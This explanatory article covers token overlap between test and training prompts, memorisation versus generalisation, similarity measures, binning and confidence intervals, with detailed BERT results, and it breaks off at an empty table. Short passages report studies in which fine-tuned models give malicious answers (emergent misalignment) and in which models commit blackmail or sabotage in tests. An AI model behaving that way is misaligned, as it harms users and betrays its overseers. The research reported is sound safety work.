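# Token overlap between test prompts and training prompts as a predictor of language model accuracy

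## Why compare test prompts with training prompts?

Token overlap measures how much of a test prompt's wording also occurs in an example from a language model's training data. Researchers use it to interpret test scores, because a model that answers most questions correctly may have learned how to do the task or may be recalling answers to very similar training questions. A common method is to find the training example most similar to each test prompt, group the test prompts by that similarity, and compare the model's accuracy across groups. Researchers can do this without access to the model's internals, using only the training text, the test text and the model's graded answers.

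### Tokens, training data and test data

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A short common word is usually one token, while "seismograph" may take several. The same text can be split in different ways, and *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior* (2026) describes how one could split a prompt in two ways that share no tokens. Counting shared tokens therefore makes sense only when both texts are split by the same program, called a tokeniser. Whole words work well enough for examples done by hand.

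Training usually has two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. Fine-tuning then trains it on a much smaller set of tuning examples, each pairing an input with the output the developers want. In one experiment in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic fine-tuned a model on about 10,000 transcripts, or 30 million tokens. The pretraining corpus of pre-1918 Polish in *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) has 3.1 billion words, which is small compared with what commercial models use.

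To find out what a model has learned, developers hold back some of the labelled examples as a test set, train the model on the rest, and then score it on the test set. This is meant to ensure that the model can't answer from memory, since it has never seen the test examples. Developers usually choose the test set at random.

### Why a random split lets near-copies through

Shuffling examples before splitting them into training and test sets works if the examples are independent of one another, but in real datasets they often are not. Elangovan, He and Verspoor (2021), in *Memorization vs. Generalization*, examined AIMed, a dataset for extracting relations between proteins from biomedical text. One sentence in AIMed can yield several examples that differ only in which proteins are marked, and shuffling spreads these examples across the training and test sets. When Elangovan and colleagues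 kept all examples from the same document on one side of the split, the average similarity between a test example and its nearest training example fell from 97 to 67 on a 100-point scale. The F-scores of three models (a combined measure of precision and recall, also out of 100) fell by 13 to 14 points.

Purchasing records have a version of the same problem because organisations buy the same things again. Gupta (2026), in *Spend Classification Without Leakage*, split the records of two US states at random and found that about 61% of the test rows in each had item text that also appeared in the training set. Gupta fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small pretrained model, to assign commodity codes. On the California data, it got 43.8% of items right overall, but 54.0% of the repeated items and only 29.6% of the new ones.

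The repeats also hid a difference between models. On the Washington data, a plain lookup of the most similar training row scored 87.5% and DistilBERT scored 87.1%, which would suggest that fine-tuning had not helped. When Gupta put all rows with identical text on the same side of the split, the lookup dropped to 79.5%, but DistilBERT dropped only to 83.0%.

Developers who have too few examples often add altered copies of the ones they have, a practice known as augmentation. In *Leakage-Aware Calibrated Decision-Level Fusion for Mental-Health Text Classification*, Boulila, Varone and colleagues (2026) used 262,276 Reddit records, of which 113,081 were augmented. After a random split, a comparison of wording flagged 29.1% of the test records as near-duplicates of training records. Tracing altered posts back to their originals showed that 50.2% of the test records shared an original with a training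 record. Among the test records that the wording comparison did not flag, the figure was 30.0%. Boulila and colleagues also cite an earlier mental-health study by Hammad and Rababah, whose score fell from about 0.96 to 0.67 after they split the data by original post and stopped oversampling the test data.

The share of test examples that also appear in the training data varies a good deal between datasets. *Information-Matched Auditing of Conversational Emotion-Shift Forecasting* (2026) covers four collections of conversations. In DailyDialog, 134 of the 1,000 test dialogues were exact copies of training dialogues. Of the other three collections, two had no exact copies and one had a single copy.

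### Between a lookup table and a rule

Memorisation here means producing an answer by recalling all or part of a stored training example. Generalisation means producing a correct answer to an input when that answer could not be recalled from a training example. *Learned or Memorized?* (2026) gives verbatim reproduction of training text as a prominent definition of memorisation. That definition is too strict for question answering, because a model can reuse a stored answer when a question is worded slightly differently from the one in training.

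A model could answer prompts in a range of ways. At one end, Elangovan and colleagues put a lookup table that answers only exact matches. They describe generalisation as the ability to cope with variation from the table's entries. At the other end is a rule that works on any input, such as the procedure for adding two numbers.

*Learning and Memorization* (Chatterjee, 2018) tested how well memorisation alone can generalise to new inputs. The task was to sort black-and-white images of handwritten digits into low (0 to 4) and high (5 to 9). A lookup table with one row for every possible image would need 2<sup>784</sup> rows. With 60,000 training images, nearly all of those rows would stay empty, so the table's answers to new images would be little better than chance. Chatterjee instead built a layered network of small tables, each of which took in a few bits and stored the answer that had most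 often gone with each pattern in training. With eight bits per table, the network classified 87% of 10,000 held-out images correctly, and with twelve bits 90%. With sixteen bits, it fitted the training images perfectly, but its held-out accuracy fell to 66%.

The same experiments contain a simpler result that bears more directly on test scores. Copying the answer of the single most similar training image gave 97% on the held-out images, one point below a convolutional neural network. So a high score on unseen items is quite compatible with a method that does nothing except find a neighbour and repeat its label. (It helps that images of the same digit look alike. Texts with the same answer need not.)

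In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) concluded that several language models also fell between the two extremes, doing basic arithmetic with neither a robust algorithm nor memorised sums. They traced how the models reached their answers and found many separate neurons that each implement a crude heuristic, for instance by activating when one of the numbers falls within a certain interval. Together these heuristics accounted for most of the correct answers.

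Nobody has found a sharp boundary between memorisation and generalisation. *SoK* (2023), a survey of memorisation in language models, treats memorisation roughly as learning with little generalisation. Repeating a fact from the training data takes none, imitating a person's writing style takes some, and writing a new story takes a lot. *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models* (2026) also describes a gradual transition between the two during training. Memorisation is not always a fault. *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines* (2024) points out that a model has to memorise that Paris is the capital of France, because it can't work this out from a rule. Memorisation becomes a problem when someone treats a score that depends on recall as evidence of a skill.

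A correct answer doesn't show whether a model has memorised or generalised. *Do Smaller Language Models Answer Contextualised Questions Through Memorisation Or Generalisation?* (Hartill, Bensemann and colleagues, 2023) contains a pair of multiple-choice questions that illustrate this. The test question is "What is a tool for indicating air pressure?", with "seismograph" and "barometer" among the options. The training data contain "Which weather instrument measures air pressure?", with the answer "barometer". A model that has only learned to associate the words "air pressure" with "barometer" will pick the right option, and so will a model that has learned what the instruments do and rules out the seismograph because it records earthquakes.

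### The reasoning behind the bins

Testing the two models on an instrument that the training questions never mention might tell them apart. The model that has learned about instruments should do about as well as before, but the model with the word association relies on a training example like the barometer one and would have no such example to use.

Binned similarity analysis groups test prompts by their similarity to the nearest training example and compares a model's scores across the groups. The simplest similarity measure is token overlap, the fraction of the test prompt's tokens that also occur in the training example, in any order. Elangovan and colleagues used a related measure based on word counts. They divided the similarity scale into four equal bands and compared a fine-tuned model's scores across them. Because some bands held very few items, they repeated the comparison with four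 groups of equal size.

A model that answers by recalling examples should become less accurate as prompts grow less similar to its training data, while a model that has learned a rule should stay accurate. Researchers therefore tend to take falling accuracy as a sign of memorisation and steady accuracy as a sign of generalisation. Either inference can be wrong, because accuracy may fall in a model that recalls nothing and hold in one that recalls a great deal.

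Recall is a real concern because fine-tuned models do memorise parts of their tuning data. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) compares sequences that small models memorised with sequences of similar initial difficulty that they did not. In four of the datasets, including a collection of emails from the company Enron, most categories of memorised sequence shared far more eight-token runs with the rest of the tuning data than the non-memorised sequences did. This overlap is within the training set, so the result links repetition to memorisation but does not show that a model draws on memorised text when it answers a test question.

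### Who uses the check

Dataset builders compare test prompts with training prompts to repair a split before anyone trains on it. For the Polish corpus, the *Wieszcz-XIX* team measured what share of each held-out document's five-word sequences also occurred in the training part. Of 2,944 held-out documents, 51 had a share of at least 90%. These were newspaper issues filed twice under neighbouring library identifiers, and books that two libraries had both scanned. The team moved all 180 documents with a share of 50% or more back into training. Builders can also prevent such overlap by keeping related items together when they split the data. *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026), whose benchmark tests whether AI tutors give in to students' mistakes, kept all variants of each trap question on the same side of the split.

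Researchers who report a gain from fine-tuning can use the comparison to address the objection that their model had already seen the test prompts, or close copies of them, in training. *TAP* (2026) reports on a model fine-tuned to refuse harmful requests and tested on 144 held-out prompts from HarmBench, a standard set of such requests. The researchers first searched for training prompts that began with the same 60 characters as a test prompt and found none. They then compared each test prompt with all 2,851 training rows by the similarity of their embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. For 78.5% of the test prompts, the nearest row scored below 0.65, where 1 would be a perfect match. They concluded that memorised near-duplicates alone were unlikely to explain the refusals, but acknowledged that the model might still have benefited from patterns common to the whole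 benchmark. Their conclusion is fair, though the 0.65 cut-off is a matter of judgement.

Safety researchers also compare test prompts with training prompts, because they need to know whether a model trained to behave a certain way on some prompts will behave the same way on others, including prompts nobody thought of. Sometimes the first step is to remove test prompts that overlap with the training data. The safety data in *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) overlapped with 196 of 1,000 test prompts from BeaverTails, another set of harmful requests, and 185 of those were exact matches, so the reported results exclude all 196.

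Researchers can also study the effect of distance from the tuning data directly. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, fine-tuned models on narrow harmful material, such as insecure code or bad medical advice, which is known to make models give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. They sorted 822 prompts by distance from the tuning data, grouped them into bins of up to 20, and had another model grade how malicious the answers were. Answers were more malicious when the prompts were closer to the tuning data. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between maliciousness and distance was −0.73, compared with −0.07 for the same models before the harmful tuning. They measured distance in the model's internal activations, from the prompts to the centre of the tuning data instead of the nearest example. They also reported the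 layer with the strongest correlation, which makes the result look somewhat stronger, but the pattern appeared in many layers.

It is less clear which kind of similarity between prompts matters. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), misbehaviour carried over most strongly when the test prompts set the same task as the tuning data, such as tutoring. Changing the subject matter made less difference.

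Good behaviour learned in training can also be limited to prompts like the training prompts. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on scenarios resembling a test in which AI systems are given an incentive to commit blackmail or sabotage. Training with carefully written responses cut the rate of misconduct on the test from 22% to about 3%, but did not lower it on separate audits. A dataset of only 3 million tokens, in which the model advises users on ethical dilemmas, worked equally well on the test and better on a broader assessment, although it resembled the test much less. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports the effects of extra training on documents about aligned or misaligned AI. Both kinds of document raised scores on chat tests above the baseline, but neither made a detectable difference when the model acted as an agent.

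### Why tuning data are easier to check than pretraining data

All these comparisons require the training text. Whoever fine-tunes a model has the tuning examples, usually thousands or hundreds of thousands of them, and can compare every test prompt with every one. For pretraining data, *A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models* (Ravaut, Ding and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes cases in which the data are known from the increasingly common ones in which they are not, as with GPT-4 and Claude 3, whose developers disclosed nothing about the training set. When the data are unknown, researchers cannot search them for contamination, meaning test items or their equivalents in the training data, and have to infer it from how the model behaves.

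Comparing prompts with pretraining data is difficult even when the data are open, because the corpora are so large. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) measured how close its prompts were to three open pretraining corpora by drawing 10,000 random documents from each and finding the nearest. This sample is large enough to compare sets of prompts on average, but any single prompt could have a closer match among the documents that were not drawn.

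A study of fine-tuning can avoid part of this problem. Hartill and colleagues wanted to know whether adding two datasets of simple numerical reasoning had taught a model to reason or had given it answers to recall. They fine-tuned the same pretrained model with and without the extra datasets, then compared the two versions on test questions that had no close match in either set of fine-tuning data. Because both versions shared the same pretraining, any near-copy of a test question in the pretraining data was available to both.

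## How is token overlap with the nearest training example computed?

A short program can run a binned similarity analysis, but almost every step involves a choice that can change which bin a test prompt falls into.

### From text to a score

The researcher first chooses which text to compare. Token overlap covers only the prompt, so it excludes the answer unless the prompt contains it, as in a multiple-choice question. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2024), which proposes a way for companies to publish overlap figures without releasing their training data, scores the question and the reference answer separately.

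The program then normalises the text so that trivial differences don't hide a match. Zhao, Fountas and Wang (2026), in *Can Large Language Model Agents Learn by Watching Tutorial Videos?*, put everything in lower case, stripped the punctuation and collapsed repeated spaces before comparing 110 test questions about chess openings with their training material. *RefinedGAW* (2026), which describes a collection of German academic web pages, also normalised numbers. That is sensible when looking for duplicate web pages but could be a mistake with arithmetic prompts. If every number became the same placeholder, "what is 7 plus 5" and "what is 9 plus 4" would be identical.

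After splitting both texts into tokens, the program counts how often each token occurs and calculates

overlap = Σ min(count in test prompt, count in training example) ÷ number of tokens in the test prompt

where the sum runs over the different tokens in the test prompt. Taking the smaller count stops a repeated word from matching more often than it should. If "the" occurs twice in the test prompt and once in the training example, it adds one to the sum. The score runs from 0, when the texts share nothing, to 1, when every token in the test prompt has a partner in the training example. Order makes no difference, so "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" score 1.

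The program repeats this comparison for every training example and keeps the highest score. Elangovan and colleagues describe the search as a short algorithm that works with any similarity function. With 1,000 test prompts and 100,000 training examples, the search takes 100 million comparisons, which is manageable when the texts are short.

### A worked example

Take the test prompt "what is the capital of france" and a training set with two examples. Example A is "what is the capital of spain", with the answer Madrid. Example B is "name the french capital city", with the answer Paris. The test prompt has six tokens. It shares five of them with A and two ("the" and "capital") with B.

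| Measure | Calculation | A (Spain) | B (French capital) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token overlap | shared tokens ÷ length of test prompt | 5/6 = 0.83 | 2/6 = 0.33 |
| Reverse fraction | shared tokens ÷ length of training example | 5/6 = 0.83 | 2/5 = 0.40 |
| Jaccard similarity | distinct shared tokens ÷ distinct tokens in either text | 5/7 = 0.71 | 2/9 = 0.22 |
| Cosine of count vectors | Σ (product of the two counts) ÷ √(Σ squared test counts × Σ squared training counts) | 5/6 = 0.83 | 2/√30 = 0.37 |

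Training example A is the nearest on all four measures, so a model that copied the answer of its nearest training example would output Madrid, which is wrong. B has the right answer but scores low, partly because "french" and "france" are different tokens and don't count as a match.

Real datasets contain many pairs like the France and Spain questions. In *Unified Text-Image Generation with Weakness-Targeted Post-Training*, Chen, Hansen-Estruch and colleagues (2026) compared the 553 prompts of GenEval, a test for image generators, with training prompts built from the same templates. Of the GenEval prompts, 123 had a Jaccard similarity of at least 0.8 with some training prompt. All of these matches were template variants that differed in, for instance, colour or spatial relation, so a picture copied from the training example would have been wrong.

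### How each measure responds to length

Token overlap divides by the length of the test prompt alone, so it doesn't penalize long training examples, which are more likely to contain any given word. If the training set also included a 500-word travel article with 250 distinct words, among them all six words of the France question, the article would score 1.00 and replace A as the nearest example, even if it never mentioned which city is the capital. Its reverse fraction would be about 0.01 and its Jaccard similarity 0.02. The reverse fraction instead favors short examples, so a training example consisting of the words "the capital" would score 1.00.

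Jaccard similarity divides the number of distinct words two texts share by the number of distinct words that appear in either. *A new simple and effective measure for bag-of-word inter-document similarity measurement* (2019) explains that texts with more words are more likely to have some in common, and that the division corrects for this. (A weighted version uses word counts, dividing the sum of the smaller counts by the sum of the larger ones.) However, the score has a ceiling when the texts differ in size. A prompt of six distinct words can't score above 0.25 against an example of 24 distinct words, even if the example contains the whole prompt word for word. In *Quantifying the Dissimilarity of Texts*, Shade and Altmann (2023) studied books and showed that the Jaccard distance (one minus the similarity) has a floor that rises with the ratio of the two lengths. The floor remains however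 long the texts are, even if both come from the same source.

Shrivastava and Li (2014), in *Asymmetric Minwise Hashing*, give an example of how Jaccard similarity can fail in a search. A search for "Five Guys" in a list of restaurants should rank "Five Guys Burgers and Fries Brooklyn New York" above "Five Kitchen Berkley", but Jaccard similarity gives both records 0.25. (The paper mistakenly prints 0.33 for the second.) Dividing the number of shared words by the number of words in the query gives 1 and 0.5, which ranks them correctly. They also point out that, for a fixed query, ranking by this fraction is the same as ranking by the number of shared words. Dividing by the length of the test prompt therefore doesn't change which training example is nearest. It matters only when scores from different test prompts go into the same bins.

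When no token repeats, cosine similarity is the geometric mean of token overlap and the reverse fraction, so it falls between them. In B, it is √(0.33 × 0.40) ≈ 0.37. When tokens repeat, cosine similarity multiplies their counts, so a word like "the" can dominate the result for long texts.

In Shade and Altmann's tests on books, Jaccard similarity did better than the overlap coefficient, even though the overlap coefficient has no length ceiling. The overlap coefficient divides the shared vocabulary by the smaller of the two vocabularies. For a short prompt and a longer training example, this is token overlap with repeats ignored. The tests measured how often each method rated two books by the same author as more alike than two books by different authors. Jaccard similarity was right 80% of the time and the overlap coefficient 67%, where guessing would give 50%. For books on the same subject,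 the figures were 63% and 50%. Prompts are far shorter than books, so the result may not carry over, but it is a reason to report more than one measure.

The similarity score can depend heavily on the training text used for comparison. For the chess test questions from Zhao and colleagues, the average maximum Jaccard similarity was 0.39 against 174 training questions but 0.18 against 2,564 chunks of video subtitles, each up to 220 tokens long. The average was lower for the subtitles even though there were nearly 15 times as many chunks as training questions. Length probably explains much of the drop, but spoken commentary also differs from quiz questions in other ways. On a cosine measure designed to detect shared topics, the averages were almost the same, at 0.42 for the training questions and 0.43 for the subtitles.

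Readers also have to check which formula a paper means by a name. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* calculates "Jaccard overlap" by dividing by the length of the test item alone, which makes it closer to token overlap than to Jaccard similarity. Its "token overlap" counts only tokens that belong to a matching run of several words, and the run may come from anywhere in the training set. In the paper's 12-word example, three of the ten three-word runs match and they cover seven words, so the "Jaccard" score is 3/10 and the "token overlap" score is 7/12.

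### Stop words, templates and word pieces

Many researchers remove stop words, which are very common words such as "the", "is" and "of", because they match almost everything. In the worked example, this leaves "capital france" as the test prompt, "capital spain" as A and "name french capital city" as B. Each training example now shares one of the test prompt's two words, so both score 0.50 and A no longer scores higher. Removing stop words can also remove meaning. When Elangovan and colleagues did so, the film review "it's still not a good movie" scored the maximum of 100 against the training example "good movie". In *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, Islam and Surdeanu (2026) removed stop words when comparing single words but kept them when comparing pairs of adjacent words.

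Instruction templates have a larger effect. Suppose every training and test prompt begins with "Answer the question below with a single word or short phrase". Those 11 words add 11 to both the number of shared tokens and the length of the test prompt. A's score rises from 5/6 to 16/17, or 0.94, and B's from 2/6 to 13/17, or 0.76. "Who wrote hamlet", which shares no tokens with the France question, gets 11/17, or 0.65. In general, a template of *k* tokens changes a score of *s* on a question of *n* tokens to (*k* + *ns*) ÷ (*k* + *n*).

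The shared template doesn't change how the training examples rank for any one test prompt, but it bunches their scores together near the top. It distorts comparisons across test prompts more, because it raises the scores of short questions more than those of long ones. A 40-word question with no words in common with the training questions would score only 11/51, or 0.22, compared with 0.65 for the six-word one. Binning prompts by these scores would partly sort them by length, and any difference in accuracy between short and long questions would look like an effect of similarity. Stripping the template before counting avoids this.

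Splitting words into pieces changes the scores too. Suppose a tokeniser splits "france" into "fr" and "ance" and "french" into "fr" and "ench", and leaves the other words whole. The test prompt now has seven tokens. A shares five of them, so its score drops to 0.71, while B gains a match on "fr" and rises to 0.43. "France" and "french" are related, but "fr" would also match a piece of "friday". Rare words also gain weight, because they usually break into more pieces. "What does a seismograph measure" and "what does a barometer measure" share four words out of five, a score of 0.80. If "seismograph" becomes four tokens, none of which occurs in "barometer", the score is 4/8, or 0.50.

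### The size of the training set

Adding training examples can never lower a test prompt's maximum overlap. If the training set contained only B, the France question would score 0.33. Adding A raises the score to 0.83.

A larger training set is more likely to contain a close match to any given test prompt. Suppose a randomly drawn training example has a 1 in 1,000 chance of scoring 0.8 or more against a particular test prompt. The chance of finding at least one such example in a training set of N examples is 1 − 0.999<sup>N</sup>, which is about 10% for 100 examples, 63% for 1,000 and almost 100% for 10,000. Test prompts will therefore tend to have higher overlap scores when a model is fine-tuned on more data, even if the extra data come from the same source. To compare datasets of different sizes, researchers can draw the same number of training examples from each.

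The results also depend on which dataset supplies the test prompts and which supplies the training set, even with a symmetric measure such as Jaccard similarity. Islam and Surdeanu compared AEGIS2.0 and WildGuardMix, two collections of prompts for training a filter that detects unsafe requests. When they searched the AEGIS2.0 training set for the nearest match to each WildGuardMix test prompt, 43.3% of the test prompts scored below 0.1 and almost none scored 0.9 or more. When they searched the WildGuardMix training set for matches to the AEGIS2.0 test prompts, only 4.0% scored below 0.1 and 10.2% scored at least 0.9. Reports of overlap between two datasets therefore need to include which one supplied the test prompts.

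Very large training sets make it impractical to compare every pair, so researchers use approximate searches, which can miss the nearest example. One common method, MinHash, represents each text as a short list of numbers. The probability that two texts have the same number at a given position equals their Jaccard similarity. With the *RefinedGAW* settings, the numbers are split into 14 groups of eight, and a pair of texts becomes a candidate match if all eight numbers agree in at least one group. A pair with a similarity of 0.8 has a 92% chance of becoming a candidate, but the chance is 56% at 0.7 and only 5% at 0.5. That may be good enough for finding duplicates, but it is a serious flaw for binned analysis because the missed pairs are the ones that belong in the middle bins.

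Ties are a smaller problem. If the training set has 50 questions of the form "what is the capital of …", they all score 0.83 against the France question unless France itself is among them. The program can keep any of them without changing the score, but their answers differ, so any later check of whether the nearest example has the right answer will depend on how the program breaks ties.

### Choosing the bins

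Once every test prompt has a maximum score, the researcher groups the prompts into bins by score and calculates accuracy, the fraction of correct answers, in each bin. Fixed-width bins divide the score scale into equal intervals, for example at 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75. They keep the same meaning across datasets, but some may be empty. Elangovan and colleagues used these four bins on BC2GM, a dataset for finding gene names in biomedical text. The second bin contained 74% of the test items, and the top bin contained 47 out of 5,000. On ChEMU, a dataset of chemical patents, the bottom bin was empty.

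Quantile binning sorts the prompts by similarity and splits them into groups of equal size. Each group then has enough prompts for a usable accuracy figure, but a single group can cover a wide range of similarity. In BC2GM, the top quarter ran from 38 to 100 on a 100-point scale, so it mixed exact copies with items that shared fairly little with the training data. The quarters also cover different ranges in different datasets. In ChEMU, a similarity of 38 was the bottom of the lowest quarter.

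A short prompt can have only a few overlap scores. A six-token prompt scores 0, 1/6, 2/6 and so on, so many prompts may have exactly the same score. If the boundary between two quantile bins falls among these tied prompts, their order in the file may determine which bin each one goes into. Reporting both kinds of bin, as Elangovan and colleagues did, makes it easier to see whether a trend depends on where the boundaries fall. Choosing the boundaries before looking at the accuracy figures also helps, because trying many different boundaries makes it more likely that one set will show a trend by chance.

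### How certain is the accuracy in a bin?

A bin with few prompts gives only a rough estimate of accuracy, so each figure needs a confidence interval. The textbook formula for an accuracy *p* measured on *n* prompts is *p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*). It relies on a normal approximation, which is inaccurate for small bins and for accuracies near 0 or 1. If a model answers all 12 prompts in a bin correctly, the formula gives an interval of zero width, even though 12 prompts are too few to establish the model's accuracy exactly.

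Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested interval formulas on 80,000 simulated evaluations of between 3 and 100 questions. An interval labelled 95% should contain the true accuracy 95% of the time, but with 100 questions the textbook interval did so only 92.5% of the time. They recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which dates from 1927. With *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the Wilson interval is

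(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For a bin with 34 correct answers out of 40, an accuracy of 0.85, the Wilson interval is 0.71 to 0.93. It narrows to 0.81 to 0.88 for 340 out of 400, and is 0.76 to 1.00 for 12 out of 12. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) compares the Wilson and textbook formulas for a classifier that found 88% of 30 positive cases. The textbook interval is 0.763 to 0.996 and the Wilson interval is 0.719 to 0.955, so the Wilson interval includes noticeably worse performance.

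A binned analysis is usually meant to show whether accuracy differs between two bins, which requires a confidence interval for the difference. Suppose the model gets 28 of 40 prompts right in a low-overlap bin and 34 of 40 in a high-overlap bin, for accuracies of 0.70 and 0.85. The standard error of the difference is √(0.70 × 0.30/40 + 0.85 × 0.15/40), or 0.09, which gives a 95% interval of roughly −0.03 to 0.33. The interval includes zero, so a gap of 15 percentage points could be due to chance with bins of this size. The normal approximation also tends to make the interval too narrow.

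All these formulas assume that the prompts are independent. Answers to prompts about the same passage, or built from the same template, tend to be right or wrong together, so 40 such prompts provide less information than 40 unrelated ones. This may be a bigger problem in high-overlap bins because template variants often end up there. Bowyer and colleagues found that the usual correction for clustered questions also failed in small samples, and they recommend a Bayesian model that includes the clusters. The Wilson interval is also unsuitable for F-scores, which are not simple proportions.

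### What counts as a high score?

A similarity of 0.4 could be high for one kind of prompt and ordinary for another, so a score needs a reference point. One option is to score pairs known to be nearly identical. Hartill and colleagues compared the training and test splits of the same datasets, where such pairs were common, and confirmed that these pairs scored close to 100 on their 100-point scale.

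Even unrelated texts share some tokens. *TokenPrint* (2026), which compares language models by the words they are most likely to produce next, notes that very frequent tokens and shared tokenisers raise Jaccard similarity whatever the prompt. It therefore reports both the raw score and its excess over a baseline. For training and test prompts, a comparable baseline would be each test prompt's maximum overlap with a set of prompts on an unrelated subject that is as large as the training set.

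Splitting one dataset at random into two halves gives another useful reference value. Each prompt in one half is scored against its nearest neighbour in the other, and the average shows how similar prompts from a single source normally are. If test prompts are about as close to the training set as the halves are to each other, the training set resembles more data from the same source as the test prompts. Many near-copies in the dataset would raise the reference value, so duplicates need to be removed before the split.

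Chen and colleagues calculated this value for several image-generation benchmarks, using embeddings instead of tokens. For GenEval, the two halves had an average similarity of 0.793. The training prompts built from GenEval's templates scored 0.869 against the benchmark, so they were closer to it than its own halves were to each other. A set of general image captions scored 0.632. For DPG-Bench, which has long, detailed prompts, the two halves scored 0.621 and the captions scored 0.368. Chen and colleagues warn that the scores depend on prompt length and that only scores for the same benchmark are comparable.

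A search through more prompts also tends to find closer matches, and each training set had roughly 3,500 prompts, whereas half of GenEval has about 277. Some of the gap between 0.793 and 0.869 may come from this size difference alone, although 73% of GenEval prompts had a template-built training prompt with exactly the same objects. Measuring overlap against several random samples of 277 training prompts each would make the two figures comparable.

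## Does accuracy rise with token overlap?

Accuracy often rises with token overlap in small fine-tuned models, but the size of the rise varies between datasets, and on some datasets it depends on the metric or the bin boundaries. Elangovan and colleagues published the most detailed evidence in April 2021. They used models that are now old, but they reported scores for every bin, including those that don't fit the pattern.

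### Four datasets and two ways of binning

They fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained model with about 110 million parameters, separately on each of four datasets. ChEMU tests whether a model can find the names of chemicals in patents, and BC2GM tests whether it can find the names of genes in biomedical sentences. The other two are classification tasks. In BC3ACT, which comes from the biomedical text-mining competition BioCreative III, the model has to pick out abstracts that describe interactions between proteins. Domain experts labelled these abstracts by hand, according to *The Protein-Protein Interaction tasks of BioCreative III*. In SST-2, one of the nine tests in the *GLUE* (2018) collection, the model has to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative.

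Elangovan and colleagues measured each test item's similarity to its nearest training item as the cosine between their word counts, excluding stop words. They then scored the model separately within four fixed similarity intervals. The main metric is accuracy for SST-2 and F1 for the other three datasets. F1 combines precision (the share of the model's positive answers that are right) with recall (the share of actual positives that the model finds). The figures in brackets in this table are the share of test items in each interval.

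| Dataset and metric | Below 0.25 | 0.25 to 0.50 | 0.50 to 0.75 | 0.75 and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChEMU, F1 | no items | 85.6 (10%) | 93.7 (60%) | 96.7 (30%) |
| BC2GM, F1 | 74.5 (19.8%) | 82.4 (74.1%) | 87.1 (5.1%) | 78.5 (0.9%) |
| BC3ACT, F1 | 56.4 (47%) | 59.9 (51%) | 63.0 (2%) | almost no items |
| BC3ACT, accuracy | 85.8 (47%) | 78.8 (51%) | 77.5 (2%) | almost no items |
| SST-2, accuracy | 85.0 (1.1%) | 93.4 (66.8%) | 92.7 (28.7%) | 96.8 (3.5%) |

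They also ranked each test set by similarity and cut it into four groups of equal size:

| Dataset and metric | Least similar quarter | Second | Third | Most similar quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChEMU, F1 | 91.3 | 93.8 | 95.6 | 97.3 |
| BC2GM, F1 | 75.4 | 79.8 | 82.1 | 85.9 |
| BC3ACT, F1 | 57.6 | 55.9 | 60.2 | 59.8 |
| BC3ACT, accuracy | 88.8 | 82.7 | 79.5 | 77.3 |
| SST-2, accuracy | 92.8 | 93.2 | 94.1 | 92.9 |

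The pattern is clearest on ChEMU, where F1 rises at every step in both tables, and precision and recall rise together. The gain by quarter is even larger on BC2GM, at 10.5 points from the bottom quarter to the top. However, the similarity score is a weak guide to how well the model will do on a new dataset. For scores between 0.25 and 0.50, F1 was 59.9 on BC3ACT, 82.4 on BC2GM and 85.6 on ChEMU.

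### Exact copies that the model got wrong

When test items are grouped into fixed intervals of similarity to the training data, F1 on BC2GM rises to 87.1 and then drops to 78.5 in the top interval, where a model that memorised its training data should do best. Of the 47 items in that interval, 41 are 100% similar to a training item. Many are fragments that mention no gene, such as "Copyright 1999 Academic Press." or the abbreviation "Biol.", so the score depends on a small number of real sentences.

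Recall fell from 90.6 to 77.5, which Elangovan and colleagues traced to six items that each had an exact copy in the training data. In one, a sentence about human chromosome 5, the model missed the "human IL-4 cytokine gene". In another, a line of statistics in brackets, it missed "LH" and "FSH". They concluded that the model did badly on these items even though it had trained on the same text. Annotators may have labeled the two copies differently, in which case a model that recalled the training answer would have been marked wrong.

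Six items are too few to outweigh the trend in the rest of the dataset. The fall in accuracy disappears in the quarters, where the 47 items are grouped with about 1,200 others.

On BC2GM, recall varied more with the similarity of the whole sentence to training sentences than with the familiarity of the gene name. Of the 6,331 genes in the test set, 2,308 have an exact match in the training set. When Elangovan and colleagues grouped genes by how closely their names matched those in the training set, recall was 84.5 for the least familiar group and 87.8 for the most familiar. When they grouped by sentence similarity, recall ranged from 81.1 to 90.6 over the first three intervals. So the model wasn't working mainly as a dictionary of gene names. Elangovan and colleagues attribute this to BERT's use of the sequence of words around a name, and they expect a dictionary-based method to benefit much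 more from familiar names.

### When F1 rises and accuracy falls

On BC3ACT the two metrics move in opposite directions, and Elangovan and colleagues suggest that class balance could explain the fall in accuracy. Half of the 2,280 training abstracts were relevant, according to *Simple and efficient machine learning frameworks for identifying protein-protein interaction relevant articles*, but only 910 of the 6,000 test abstracts (15%) were. The relevant test abstracts were slightly closer to the training data, with a mean similarity of 0.29 against 0.26 for the others, so intervals with higher similarity contain a higher proportion of relevant abstracts.

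The published scores make it possible to check this explanation, because precision, recall and accuracy together determine the share of relevant abstracts in an interval:

share = (1 − accuracy) ÷ (recall × (1 − precision) ÷ precision + 1 − recall)

For the whole test set, the formula gives 15.1%, close to the true 15.2%. The second column below shows the shares it gives for the three intervals with usable scores. The last column shows the false alarm rate, calculated from the same figures.

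| Similarity | Relevant abstracts as a share of the interval | Relevant abstracts that the model found | Irrelevant abstracts that it flagged as relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
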